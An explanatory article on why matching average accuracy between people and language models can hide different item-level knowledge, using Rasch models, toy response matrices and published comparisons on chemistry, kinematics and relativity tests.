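# Why average accuracy can hide differences between what people and language models know

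## Test items, scores and the two populations being compared

Language models are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce and answer text. Researchers often measure what these models know the way schools measure what pupils know, by setting a test and counting the right answers. The result is usually an accuracy, the percentage of questions answered correctly. A model and a group of people can reach the same accuracy without knowing the same things, since two test-takers can each get half of a test right and have no right answers in common. To compare people and models more closely, researchers borrow from psychometrics, the study of how to measure ability and other mental traits, where a single test question is called an *item*.

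### The response matrix

The raw material of every comparison is a response matrix, a table with one row for each test-taker and one column for each item. A cell holds 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Five invented pupils who sit a four-item arithmetic test might produce this matrix, here with totals in the margins:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
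| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Carla | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Dev | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Eva | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Item facility | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | |

Ten of the twenty cells hold a 1, so the overall average is 50%. The row totals are the pupils' scores, and their spread (two 3s, one 2 and two 1s) is the score distribution. Each column average is that item's facility, the share of the group that answers it correctly, so easier items have higher facilities. Here the facilities fall from 80% on item 1 to 20% on item 4.

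Each summary leaves out information. Ana and Ben have the same score, but Ana solved item 3 and missed item 4, while Ben did the reverse. The item facilities show that item 3 was hard for this group, but not that Eva, one of the two weakest pupils, got it right. The overall average leaves out the most, because any table of this size with ten 1s gives 50%.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

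Item facility depends on who takes the test. The same fraction problem can have a facility of 90% in a strong class and 40% in a weak one. Hambleton and Jones (1993), in *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory*, call this sample dependence a main shortcoming of the older item statistics. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that psychometricians have developed since the 1950s, is one way to address it. It uses the response matrix to estimate an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each item, both on the same scale. "Ability" here means only whatever the test measures, as Livingston (2020) explains in *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory*, a formula-free guide from the American testing organisation ETS.

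The simplest member of the family is the Rasch model, after Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. It also goes by the name of one-parameter logistic model, or 1PL:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

The chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. If the two are equal, the exponential is 1 and the chance is one half. A test-taker whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty has a chance of 1/(1 + 0.37), or 0.73, and one whose ability is one unit below has a chance of 0.27. Livingston interprets these probabilities as proportions of test-takers with the same ability, so 0.70 means that 70% of them would get the item right.

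The model's advantage over facility is that an item's difficulty stays the same whichever group takes the test, while its facility, the proportion of people who answer it correctly, depends on the group. For example, if an item has difficulty 0, half of a group whose members all have ability 0 will answer it correctly, compared with 73% of a group whose members all have ability 1.

This stability comes from the model's strict assumptions. One number per test-taker has to capture everything about that person's chances on every item. Livingston acknowledges that many real tests break this rule, such as a history test that mixes government, technology and the arts, but says the models can still be good enough for practical use. The Rasch model also implies that if item 4 is harder than item 3 for one person, it is harder for everybody. It gives the same estimated ability to people who have the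 same score on the same items, so it can't distinguish Ana from Ben. He-Yueya, Ma and colleagues (2024) call stable difficulties across different groups "potentially a strong assumption" in *Psychometric Alignment*, a study of how well language models reproduce the spread of human knowledge. Whether the assumption holds between people and language models has to be tested with data.

According to Livingston, most experts would want at least 150 responses to each item to estimate its difficulty with the Rasch model. The responses also have to vary. If every test-taker gets an item right, the data show that it was easy for them but not how easy.

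The Rasch model has two common extensions. The two-parameter model adds discrimination, which is how sharply an item separates test-takers above a certain ability from those below it. The three-parameter model also includes guessing, the chance that someone of very low ability still picks the right option. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the US government's testing programme for schools, uses the three-parameter model for multiple-choice items, according to NCES's *The Three-Parameter Logistic Model* (2008). With a guessing value of 0.25, a test-taker two units below an item's difficulty has a 0.34 chance of answering correctly, compared with 0.12 under the Rasch model.

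### What a population knows

In this research, "human knowledge" always means the knowledge of a particular group. He-Yueya and colleagues used three groups: pupils in England, mostly aged 11 and 12, who answered mathematics questions on the Eedi learning platform; American children between 16 and 30 months old, whose parents reported which words they could say; and English speakers learning Spanish on the app Duolingo. A description of what a group knows includes which members know which items, and so how the members differ. Nobody can observe this knowledge directly, so the response matrix serves as the evidence for it.

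*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a well-known set of answers from 536 middle-school students to 15 fraction-subtraction problems. A score on this test can take only 16 values, from 0 to 15, but the students produced 267 different patterns of right and wrong answers. The test draws on five skills, including simplifying a fraction and borrowing from a whole number, and students with the same total may lack different skills.

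A language model that takes the test once produces one row of data, and repeated runs usually add little. Zhou and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the fraction test 536 times, with a short instruction to predict a typical examinee's answers, and got only five distinct response patterns. Nearly two thirds of the runs were entirely correct. Even so, the abilities estimated from these runs had a standard deviation of 0.96, close to the students' 1.00. The other seven model configurations had standard deviations below 0.45.

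A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation and draws one at random. A setting called temperature makes the unlikely continuations more or less probable. If almost all of the probability is on one answer, repeated draws return that answer. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, asked 108 people and the model Llama 3.3 70B to read sentences containing "even" or "only" and rate, from 1 to 5, how able a person must be. For the "only" sentences, people averaged 4.31. The model answered 5 in all 2,400 runs, and on a subset of sentences its ratings stayed highly stable as the temperature went from 0 to 2. Brousse and Radpour argue that variation between runs is "noise around a single fixed judgment", while variation between people comes from real differences in how they interpret the sentence.

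Some models are less rigid. In *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations*, Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026) gave people and models a cue word and recorded the first word each gave in response. People produced an average of 38.4 different responses per cue. At temperature 1, Mistral produced 14.5, Llama 6.8 and Qwen 1.4. At temperature 2, Mistral rose to 33.8 and Llama to 27.5, but Qwen, the largest model, reached only 2.6 and in the researchers' view resembled "a single prototypical agent". A high temperature can therefore bring some models near the human amount of variety, but it is still the wrong kind of variety for a test. A student who cannot borrow from a whole number will tend to fail all the items that require borrowing, whereas random sampling scatters errors across items regardless of the skills they require.

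### Four ways to make a model population

A single model is not a group, so researchers have to construct a model population, which is a set of answer sheets from language models that they treat as a group of test-takers. There are four common ways to do this, and studies often combine them.

The most direct way to get a population of models is to give different models the same test. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) treated more than 20 models as synthetic examinees. They recorded the models' right and wrong answers on medical, English-language and college-admission tests in a matrix with one row per model, then fitted a Rasch model to it. The differences between rows are real here, because the models differ in size and training. But 20 or so rows is well short of 150, and there is no reason to expect models from a handful of companies to differ from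 one another in the way pupils do.

Running each model repeatedly produces more answer sheets to compare with people's. He-Yueya and colleagues gave 50 Eedi mathematics questions to ten open models, 15 times each and at three temperatures, to produce 150 answer sheets for comparison with those of 150 pupils. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, ran six chatbots 20 times each and pooled the results as 120 "artificial students". The chatbots were an older and a newer version from each of three companies, and the distribution of ability in the pooled group had two peaks, one for each generation. Because the only lasting differences are those among the six chatbots, a group like this is much less varied than its 120 rows suggest.

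Other researchers use a single model and vary its persona, a description, placed before the test, of the person whose answers the model should give. He-Yueya and colleagues based their personas on the records of real pupils, such as an 11-year-old girl eligible for free school meals. In one case, when GPT-3.5 answered as toddlers, the responses varied so little that the researchers could not fit a Rasch model to them. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) describes personas of varying ability, on the ground that a question's difficulty depends on who answers it as well as on its content.

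Zhou and colleagues also described each simulated student's skills. They marked each of the five fraction skills as mastered or not, which gives 32 possible profiles, and turned each profile into plain sentences about what the student can and cannot do. When all profiles were equally likely, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 133 answer patterns, up from 5. When they drew the profiles in the proportions estimated for the real students, the number fell to 56, probably because about a third of the simulated students then had every skill and little reason to make mistakes. Both figures are far below 267, but the added variety does relate to fractions.

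The last method uses a model's answer probabilities instead of answer sheets. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) treated the probabilities that a model gives to the letters A, B, C and D as the shares of a group choosing each option. If the correct letter has a probability of 0.6, the imagined group has an item facility of 60%. They asked each question four times with the options in rotated order, since the order affects the answer, and averaged the results. Large models put nearly all the probability on one option, so the researchers also raised the temperature until the probabilities came as close as possible to the human shares. They tuned it on the same human answers that they used for the comparison, so their results are a best case.

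This method yields facilities and the shares of the wrong options, but no rows, so it gives no scores and no individuals who know one thing and not another. Säuberli and colleagues also read the same probabilities as the chances of one test-taker of average ability, and the two readings can give different results. Suppose half of a group has ability −2, the other half has ability 2, and an item has difficulty 1. Under the Rasch model, a person of average ability, 0, has a 27% chance of getting it right, but the group's facility is 39%.

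### Describing ability and replacing people

Researchers compare people and models for two purposes. One is to describe what models can do relative to people. Tufino (2026), for instance, gave three recent models a 21-item test of classical relativity built for physics students. Tufino chose a test that was not yet public because the models' training data may include older tests. The other purpose is to help teachers design assessments with chatbot use in mind. Zeinfeld and colleagues wanted to find the items on which chatbots do unusually well or badly for this reason.

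The other purpose is to use language models' answers in place of people's. Finding out how difficult a new test item is requires a field test on real people, which is slow and expensive. For example, more than 300 medical students answered each of the licensing-exam items that Li and colleagues used. Zhou and colleagues put the cost of simulating 100 examinees at from 3 cents or less to about 14 dollars. He-Yueya and colleagues mention that simulated people might also guide decisions about teaching materials and public policy.

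A model that answers every item correctly is an informative result for someone describing the model's ability, but it doesn't help a test developer predict which items pupils will struggle with, because there are no errors from which to estimate difficulty. To substitute for people, a population of models must fail on the items where people fail. Säuberli and colleagues concluded that the models they tried were not reliable enough for this without further training.

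## Why an equal average does not mean equal knowledge

A matching average does not show that models fail on the same items as pupils. The argument has three premises:

1. An average depends only on how many right answers the response matrix contains.
2. The same number of right answers can fall in different cells of the matrix.
3. Where the right answers fall reflects what the test-takers know.

If all three are true, two groups can have equal averages and know different things.

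Two test-takers can have the same average accuracy but answer different items correctly, because the average does not depend on which items they get right. How much their right answers can differ depends on how high the average is. If each gets 50% right, they may have no right answers in common. If each gets 82% right, both must be right on at least 64% of the items (82 + 82 − 100), and at 95% the minimum overlap is 90%. An equal average can therefore hide the largest differences on tests of middling difficulty, and only small ones when both scores are close to perfect.

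Differences in which questions are answered correctly do not always reflect differences in knowledge. Pupils guess, so even two samples of pupils from the same school would give somewhat different patterns of right answers. A difference between people and models is meaningful only if it is larger than the difference between two such samples. Answer format can also create differences. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, compared two variants of Mistral 7B on 250 questions about which edit of a name is humorous. The variants got 109 and 113 right. One did about 30 percentage points better when the correct option was A, and the other about 35 points better when it was C. These gaps may reflect how often each variant picks a given letter more than its grasp of humour.

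### Toy matrices with the same average

Suppose four people and two groups of four models take the same four-item test. Each string of digits is one test-taker's row in the response matrix.

| | People | Reversed models | Uniform models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1110, 1100, 1100, 1000 | 0111, 0011, 0011, 0001 | 1100, 1100, 1100, 1010 |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Scores | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
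| Facilities, items 1 to 4 | 1, 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1 | 1, 0.75, 0.25, 0 |

The reversed models have the same average and score distribution as the people, so scores alone do not distinguish the two groups. But every person solves item 1 and fails item 4, while every reversed model does the opposite. The two sets of facilities have a correlation of −1, the lowest possible value.

Each item is exactly as easy for the uniform models as it is for the people, but all four models score 2, so the test cannot rank them. Among the people, the best scorer gets three times as many items right as the weakest. Matching item facilities therefore don't guarantee matching scores, or vice versa.

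Real groups are unlikely to differ this neatly. The toy cases show only what is possible, but one counterexample is enough to show that equal scores do not imply equal knowledge.

### Levels of agreement

Either the scores or the item facilities are enough to calculate the overall average, but even both together usually leave open who knows what.

Suppose a test has two fraction items followed by two geometry items. In a group of four specialists, two pupils answer only the fraction items correctly and two answer only the geometry items correctly, so each pupil knows one topic completely and the other not at all. In a group of four generalists, two pupils answer only the first item on each topic correctly and two answer only the second, so each pupil knows half of each topic. Every pupil in both groups scores 2 out of 4, and half of each group answers any given item correctly.

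*The Snake Algorithm* (Nie, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a paper on sampling tables of 0s and 1s, describes a move that turns one such table into another. It applies when, of two items, one test-taker has solved only the first and another has solved only the second. Swapping their results on these items changes neither test-taker's score nor the share of test-takers who solved each item. Two of these swaps turn the specialists into the generalists.

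A four-by-four table can have exactly eight right answers, and so an average of 50%, in 12,870 ways. In 1,296 of these tables, every test-taker scores 2, and in 90 of those, every item also has a facility of 50%. However, only one table fits the scores and facilities of the people in the toy example. Each of them solved everything that anyone with a lower score solved, so no answers can be swapped without changing a score or a facility. For larger tables, the number of possibilities usually grows exponentially with size, as Nie and colleagues note.

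A table of right and wrong answers also omits which wrong option a test-taker chose. In one mathematics question from He-Yueya and colleagues' data, Jo expands 8 × (4 + 7) to 8 × 4 + 7, Paul expands it to 8 × 4 + 8 × 7, and the pupil must say who is correct. A pupil who picks "Only Jo" has probably forgotten to multiply the 7, while one who picks "Neither is correct" has made some other mistake. Both pupils receive a 0. Items with two options are the exception, because they have only one wrong answer.

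The levels relate to one another as follows, leaving aside averages of 0% and 100%, which fix every right and wrong answer.

| If two groups agree on | They must also agree on | They can still differ in |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Nothing else | Scores, facilities, patterns and wrong options |
| Score distribution | Average | Facilities, patterns and wrong options |
| Item facilities | Average | Scores, patterns and wrong options |
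| Every test-taker's pattern of right and wrong answers | Average, scores and facilities | Wrong options |
| Every test-taker's chosen options | Everything above | Nothing that the answers record |

Opinion surveys have no right answers, but they show the same gap between overall results and individual answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares model answers with people's answers to two large surveys, the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. The models reproduced a group's spread of answers much better than they predicted individuals' answers. They matched the group most closely when the researchers asked for the spread directly instead of for one person's answer. A close match to a group's spread is not evidence that a model can predict how a particular person answered.

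### Shuffling real pupils' answers

He-Yueya and colleagues used real data to show that the same score can come from different right answers. They took 150 pupils' answers to 50 mathematics questions from Eedi and randomly shuffled each pupil's right and wrong answers across the questions. A pupil with 30 right answers still had 30, but on randomly chosen questions, so that pupil might now fail the easiest question and solve the hardest.

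The shuffling changed nobody's score, so this synthetic population had the same score distribution as the pupils. The researchers then fitted a Rasch model to each population. The two sets of estimated item difficulties had a correlation of 0.07, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The procedure should produce a result near zero. Shuffling gives every question the same expected facility, which is the pupils' overall average. With 150 pupils, a question's facility varies around that average by chance, with a standard deviation of at most about four percentage points. The synthetic facilities therefore clustered around the average, while the pupils' own facilities were much more spread out. The remaining differences in difficulty were noise, so there was no reason to expect them to correlate with anything.

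The demonstration therefore proves that two groups' scores can match perfectly even when the items that are hard for one group are unrelated to those that are hard for the other. It does not show how much actual language models differ from people, because models' right answers are not randomly distributed across items. The synthetic population is also a milder case than the reversed models, since shuffling removes the order of difficulty but does not reverse it.

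Shuffling each column instead of each row would preserve the share of pupils who answered each question correctly. But right answers would no longer be concentrated among the strong pupils, so pupils' scores would be closer together.

### When the total score is enough

Equal scores support a conclusion of equal knowledge if a single Rasch model describes every test-taker. Two test-takers of equal ability then have the same chance of success on every item, and the total score contains all the information about ability that the answers can provide, a property statisticians call sufficiency. In *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*, Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024) conclude that under this model one can ignore which items a person got right.

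A two-item test shows why. Let item 1 have difficulty −1 and item 2 difficulty 1, and consider people who get exactly one of them right. The Rasch formula gives

P(only item 1 right) / P(only item 2 right) = exp(difficulty of item 2 − difficulty of item 1)

Ability cancels out of the ratio, which here is exp(2), or about 7.4. So 88% of the people with a score of 1 solved the easier item, whatever their ability. Once we know that someone scored 1, we learn nothing more about their ability by finding out which item they solved.

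*Why Fuss about Statistical Sufficiency?* (Linacre, 1992) illustrates sufficiency with an examination board that passes or fails each candidate on one randomly chosen item out of 20. Later the board receives only total scores. It again picks a random item for each candidate, uses the total to calculate the probability that the candidate solved it, and passes the candidate with that probability. In the long run, the decisions are just as accurate as before. *Ordering Individuals with Sum Scores* (Zwitser and Maris, 2025) treats sufficiency as a matter of accountability, because conclusions drawn from a total should be the same as those drawn from the complete answers.

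A weaker justification for using total scores covers many more tests, including those that do not fit the strict Rasch model. Sijtsma and colleagues cite a 1988 proof by the statistician Grayson that people with higher totals have higher ability on average. The proof assumes that all items measure one ability, that the chance of success never falls as ability rises, and that answers are independent of one another among people of equal ability.

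All of this assumes that each item is equally difficult for everyone. Suppose a quarter of a group scores 0 on the two-item test, half scores 1 and a quarter scores 2. With the difficulties above, 69% of the group answers item 1 correctly and 31% answers item 2 correctly. In a second group with the same scores but the opposite difficulties, these percentages are reversed. Knowing which items people solved doesn't help estimate ability within one group, but it is essential for finding out whether each item is equally difficult for both groups. Linacre notes that the total score is no longer sufficient when items work differently for different test-takers.

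Psychometricians use the term parameter invariance for the assumption that each question has the same difficulty for every group. He-Yueya and colleagues give the example of a mathematics test taken by native English speakers and by people still learning English. If some questions use harder language than others, those questions may be relatively harder for the learners, and subtracting a single shared difficulty from each person's ability no longer predicts everyone's chance of answering correctly. A difference in ability alone does not cause this problem. In a simulation with two groups of 200 that differed in average ability but shared the same question difficulties, the difficulties estimated from each group correlated at about 0.95. Unequal averages therefore don't prove that two groups find different questions hard.

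Invariance can fail even when a Rasch model fits each group well. *The equivalence of LLTMs depends on the design* (2010) describes two groups whose answers each follow the Rasch model, although two items swap places in the order of difficulty between the groups. Similarly, the shuffled pupils' answers fit a Rasch model in which all 50 questions are equally difficult. Invariance can also fail between groups of people. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Significance Tests* (2023) reports strong evidence against a single Rasch model for both genders when the alternative is a separate model for each.

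There is even less reason to assume that equal averages mean equal knowledge when comparing people with language models. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) point out that test developers choose and calibrate items on a particular human population. They say scores can be compared only if the test has measurement invariance, which requires that test-takers with the same level of a trait have the same distribution of answers whichever group they belong to. Without it, a model's score may not mean the same thing as a person's.

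Sühr and colleagues' main example is a personality questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5. In one reference sample, people's average on each trait lay between 2.89 and 3.66. Some items have reversed wording, so an answer of 4 is scored as 2. If half the items are reversed, a model that answers 4 to everything averages 3, which is within the human range even though the model gave the same answer regardless of the question. Sühr and colleagues conclude that similar aggregate scores are neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a shared trait.

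There is some indirect evidence that people and language models find different questions hard. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US government's standards institute, NIST, estimated how difficult a set of expert-level science questions was for 22 models. The estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned. NIST suggests that people and models may find different questions hard, or that the writers may have misjudged what is hard for people. Deciding between these explanations would require people's answers to the questions.

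*Beyond Scalar Invariance* (Sočan, 2026) shows that people from different groups with the same score can have different expected levels of a trait, even when the test items measure it in the same way in each group. A score contains measurement error, so the best estimate of a person's level lies between their score and their group's average. Suppose pupils average 50% and models 80%, and one of each scores 65%. If 90% of the variation in scores within each group reflects real differences, the best estimates are 63.5% for the pupil and 66.5% for the model. If only 60% of the variation reflects real differences, the estimates are 59% and 71%. The two estimates are equal when the groups have the same average and equally reliable scores.

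### When the average is the quantity wanted

For some decisions, it doesn't matter which items a test-taker gets right. Suppose a company uses a model to answer 10,000 routine queries a month, with a fixed mix of queries and the same cost for every mistake. At 90% accuracy, it should expect 1,000 mistakes a month, and their total cost would be the same whichever queries they fell on. The company therefore needs only the average to make its decision. Sijtsma and colleagues argue that the value of total scores ultimately depends on how well they predict events that matter. Even Sühr and colleagues accept benchmark averages as a way to rank models and encourage progress, as long as nobody reads them as measurements of intelligence.

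The company still has to decide whether it means average accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark or on the wider population of similar questions, a distinction NIST makes. Estimates for the wider population are less certain because a different selection of questions would have given a somewhat different result. Two models can therefore differ significantly in accuracy on the benchmark but not on the wider population.

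Average accuracy is a less reliable guide to knowledge when the mix of tasks changes, because it is a weighted sum of accuracies on different kinds of item, and the weights are often arbitrary. Sühr and colleagues observe, for example, that the popular benchmark MMLU contains 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. If one model gets 80% in law and 50% in chemistry, and another gets 70% and 90%, the first leads by 76% to 73% on these 2,066 questions. But the second leads by 80% to 65% if the two subjects have equal weight.

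Average scores also cause a problem in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It uses averages because item-level results are unavailable for many benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would therefore practically double its influence on the scale, although no model's answers would have changed.

OpenBuddy and Smaug, two models built on Llama 3 70B, scored 64.97% and 64.85% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. According to Luo and colleagues, this is a difference of seven right answers in 5,761. OpenBuddy was better at judging the order of adjectives, and Smaug was better at logical deduction about three objects. Smaug is therefore the better choice for someone who needs those deductions, despite its slightly lower average.

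Unequal stakes have the same effect as a changed mix of questions, because a wrong answer about a drug dose should count for more than one about opening hours. Two groups have equal averages under every possible weighting only if they have the same facility on every item. It is therefore best to look for agreement on item facilities when it is uncertain which tasks will come up or how serious mistakes will be.

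An average score is not detailed enough to plan teaching. The people in the toy example need help with item 4, which none of them can solve, whereas the reversed models would need help with item 1. Item facilities are enough to choose a lesson topic for the whole class, but dividing the class into groups requires each student's pattern of answers. The class of specialists and the class of generalists differ only in these patterns, yet the specialists would benefit from separate lessons in fractions and geometry, while the generalists all have gaps in both topics.

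Replacing people with simulations can go wrong even when the simulated scores look perfect. A correct score distribution is enough if a test developer only wants to know how many pupils will pass an existing test. But a developer choosing items for a new test needs to know how hard each item is. The reversed models would put the items in exactly the wrong order of difficulty, and the shuffled pupils would make them all look about equally hard.

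The benefit of combining people with models depends on whether they fail on the same questions. If a person and a model are each right 82% of the time, at least one of them is right on 82% of questions when they always fail together, and on every question when they never do. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), people and Gemini 3 Pro used the same search tool to answer 500 questions about a large collection of documents, and each was right about 82% of the time. People solved 54 questions that the model missed, and the model solved 53 that people missed.

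Always choosing the better of the two answers would therefore raise accuracy to about 93%. If people's errors had been unrelated to the model's, accuracy would have reached about 97%, so the two found some of the same questions hard. The gain depends on someone recognising the right answer whenever people and the model disagree.

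## Tests on which people and models scored alike on different questions

### A chemistry test

Two groups with similar average scores can differ widely on single items, as results from a high-school chemistry test show. Zeinfeld and colleagues compared the answers of 931 students preparing for their final exam with the pooled answers of six chatbots. The test had 22 multiple-choice items, and they published the share of each group that got each item right. These shares average 71% for the students and 76% for the chatbots. These averages and the other summary figures for this test were calculated from the published table.

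Although the averages are only 5 points apart, the mean gap on a single item is 26 points. The chatbots lead on 14 items, by an average of 25 points, and the students lead on the other 8, by an average of 30, so most of the differences cancel out. On half of the items, the gap is more than 30 points:

| Item | Topic, where described | Students (%) | Chatbots (%) | Chatbots' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
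| 17 | Conservation of mass | 48.4 | 97.9 | +49.5 |
| 16 | Concentration of solutions | 42.9 | 91.7 | +48.8 |
| 20 | – | 55.2 | 100.0 | +44.8 |
| 19 | Oxidation and reduction | 37.4 | 80.2 | +42.8 |
| 3 | – | 60.3 | 91.7 | +31.4 |
| 12 | Dissolving table salt | 56.3 | 86.5 | +30.2 |
| 7 | Diagrams of solutions | 96.8 | 66.7 | −30.1 |
| 14 | Gas volume and mass | 82.7 | 45.8 | −36.9 |
| 15 | Gas volumes | 78.3 | 36.5 | −41.8 |
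| 22 | – | 65.8 | 24.0 | −41.8 |
| 6 | Diagrams of solutions | 91.8 | 47.9 | −43.9 |

Random sampling alone would produce much smaller gaps. The chatbots' percentages are all multiples of 1/96, which suggests that the table uses 96 of their 120 answer sheets. If 96 randomly chosen students replaced the chatbots, they would differ from the remaining students by an average of only 3 or 4 percentage points per item.

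Across all 22 items, the correlation between students' and chatbots' proportions of correct answers is −0.07, so an item that is easy for students is no more likely than any other to be easy for the chatbots. This estimate is rough because there are so few items, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.48 to 0.36. The interval still rules out the close agreement one would expect between two samples of students.

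The chatbots' 76% also combines the weaker older versions with the stronger newer ones. The table doesn't separate the generations, but it does limit what each could have scored. If each supplied half of the answer sheets, the newer chatbots got item 22 right at most 48% of the time, even assuming the older ones always failed it, compared with 66% for the students. With the same split, the older chatbots must have been right at least 60% of the time on items 16, 17, 19 and 20, where the students never got above 55%. Some of the largest gaps therefore hold for both generations or for the newer one alone. But the averages are similar partly because the generations were pooled, since the newer chatbots alone would have been further ahead of the students.

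Zeinfeld and colleagues compared students and chatbots of equal ability and picked out eight items on which they performed differently. Two chemistry experts then discussed what these items had in common. They thought the chatbots did well where applying a rule leads to the answer but intuition misleads students. Item 12, for example, can mislead students who share the common belief that table salt consists of atoms, when it consists of ions that separate in water. On item 17, the chatbots considered the mass of the whole experimental system, not just that of the original piece of metal.

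The experts attributed the chatbots' failures to diagrams, wording and long calculations. Items 6 and 7 use pictures that follow unstated conventions, such as leaving out the water molecules in a solution. In item 15, the remark that the gas volumes "were measured under the same conditions" is a hint that volumes are proportional to amounts of substance. Item 14 gives the volume of one mole of gas, which applies only to the gases in the reaction, not to the liquids.

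The experts made this interpretation knowing which group had done better on each item, and they did not examine other items for comparison. They credit the chatbots with keeping track of a solution through several steps on item 16, but they blame a calculation with several steps for the errors on item 14, so the number of steps can't explain the difference between the two items. They also don't explain items 20 and 22, which have two of the largest gaps.

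### Graphs of motion in 2023

The same pattern appeared as soon as ChatGPT could process images. In October 2023, Polverini and Gregorcic gave ChatGPT screenshots of a 26-item test about graphs of position, velocity and acceleration, running each item 60 times. *Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics* (Polverini and Gregorcic, 2023) compares the results with those of 471 students taking a high-school-level physics course. ChatGPT averaged 41.7% and the students 47%.

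The students' scores varied much more than ChatGPT's. The middle half of the students scored between 7 and 17 points, while the middle half of ChatGPT's scores on 60 tests fell between 10 and 12. One likely reason is that every item went into a separate chat, so getting one item right did not make ChatGPT more likely to get another right. A student who understands graphs, by contrast, tends to do well on most of the test.

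ChatGPT's scores on individual items were much more extreme than the students'. It got items 3, 10 and 19 right in every run, whereas the students did best on item 17, which 70% of them got right. ChatGPT got item 17 right in only 5% of runs. Items 5 and 6 both ask for the slope of a graph at a given moment, and the students found them about equally hard, with 39% and 46% answering correctly. ChatGPT got item 5 right in 7% of runs and item 6 in 75%.

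To find out where the errors came from, Polverini and Gregorcic read 780 of the written answers and judged the physics reasoning separately from the description of the graph. The reasoning was correct in 70% of answers and the description in 31%. On item 4, which asks how far a lift travels in three seconds, ChatGPT chose the right method every time but the right answer 10% of the time. When the researchers replaced the graph with a description in words, ChatGPT answered correctly in all 60 runs.

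That experiment used a single item, and misread graphs don't explain all of ChatGPT's errors. Item 17 shows velocity as a horizontal line, which means the object's position changes at a steady rate. ChatGPT described the line correctly but still reasoned wrongly about the motion. In one answer, it concluded that the object had a constant, non-zero acceleration, which contradicts its own description.

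Newer chatbots later showed a similar weakness. In *Evaluating vision-capable chatbots in interpreting kinematics graphs*, Polverini and Gregorcic (2024) gave the same test to eight chatbots and found that they generally did better on tasks that relied on language than on tasks that relied on images.

By May 2024, ChatGPT's average score had moved ahead of students' on a test of electricity and magnetism, according to *Performance of ChatGPT on tasks involving physics visual representations* (2024). ChatGPT-4o chose the right letter on 59.8% of the 31 items, compared with 53.4% for 12,214 university students. Its score rises to 67% if its answers are graded on content instead, because it sometimes worked out the right answer but named the wrong letter.

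Even with that more generous scoring, the students did better on ten items. Four of these belong to a set that typically requires the right-hand rule, which is used to find directions in three-dimensional magnetism problems. ChatGPT led by more than 50 percentage points on six items that require formal and mathematical reasoning, averaging 93% to the students' 28%. It scored 80% or more on 14 items and 20% or less on six, while the students' scores were that high or that low on only five items.

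### A relativity test for newer models

Newer models no longer match students' averages on tests of this kind. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) tested two Gemini 3 models and GPT-5.2 on relativity in classical mechanics, meaning how motion looks to observers who are themselves moving. In December 2025 and January 2026, they gave each model each of the test's 21 items 30 times, and compared the results with those of 267 first-year physics students. GPT-5.2's reasoning mode, which lets the model work through a problem before answering, was off in the main experiment and on in a follow-up.

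| Percentage correct | Students | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2, reasoning off | GPT-5.2, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 4: drone seen from a boat | 84 | 93 | 40 | 0 | 13 |
| Item 11 | 30 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Item 15: liquid on a frictionless slope | 21 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 90 |
| Item 16: liquid on a slope with friction | 39 | 57 | 33 | 3 | 13 |
| Item 17: pendulum in free fall | 31 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
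| Item 20 | 53 | 93 | 13 | 10 | 50 |
| Average of all 21 items | 61.5 | 97.0 | 88.6 | 73.3 | 85.9 |

GPT-5.2 without reasoning came closest to the students' average, scoring 12 points higher. Its mean gap from the students on a single item, calculated from the full table of results, was 33 points, and the students did better on seven items. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the students on only three items, and Gemini 3 Flash on none. For a model like Flash, the average can hide few weaknesses. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 89% but failed one item in 26 of 30 runs, while the students got that item right more than half the time.

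The students' results also varied widely on the 11 items that all three models got right in close to 100% of runs, ranging from 30% to 86% correct. One of these, item 11, was among the hardest for students, and more of them chose one particular wrong answer than the right one.

The models' worst items mostly had drawings that were hard to interpret. In item 4, a man on a bridge watches a boat travel along a river while a drone flies straight across the river. The question is how fast the drone moves relative to the boat. Since the boat and drone move at right angles, the drone must appear faster from the boat than from the bridge. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 answered in all 30 runs that the problem could not be solved without numbers. Tufino and colleagues judged that it had misread the drone's direction each time, then applied physics that was correct for the direction it had assumed.

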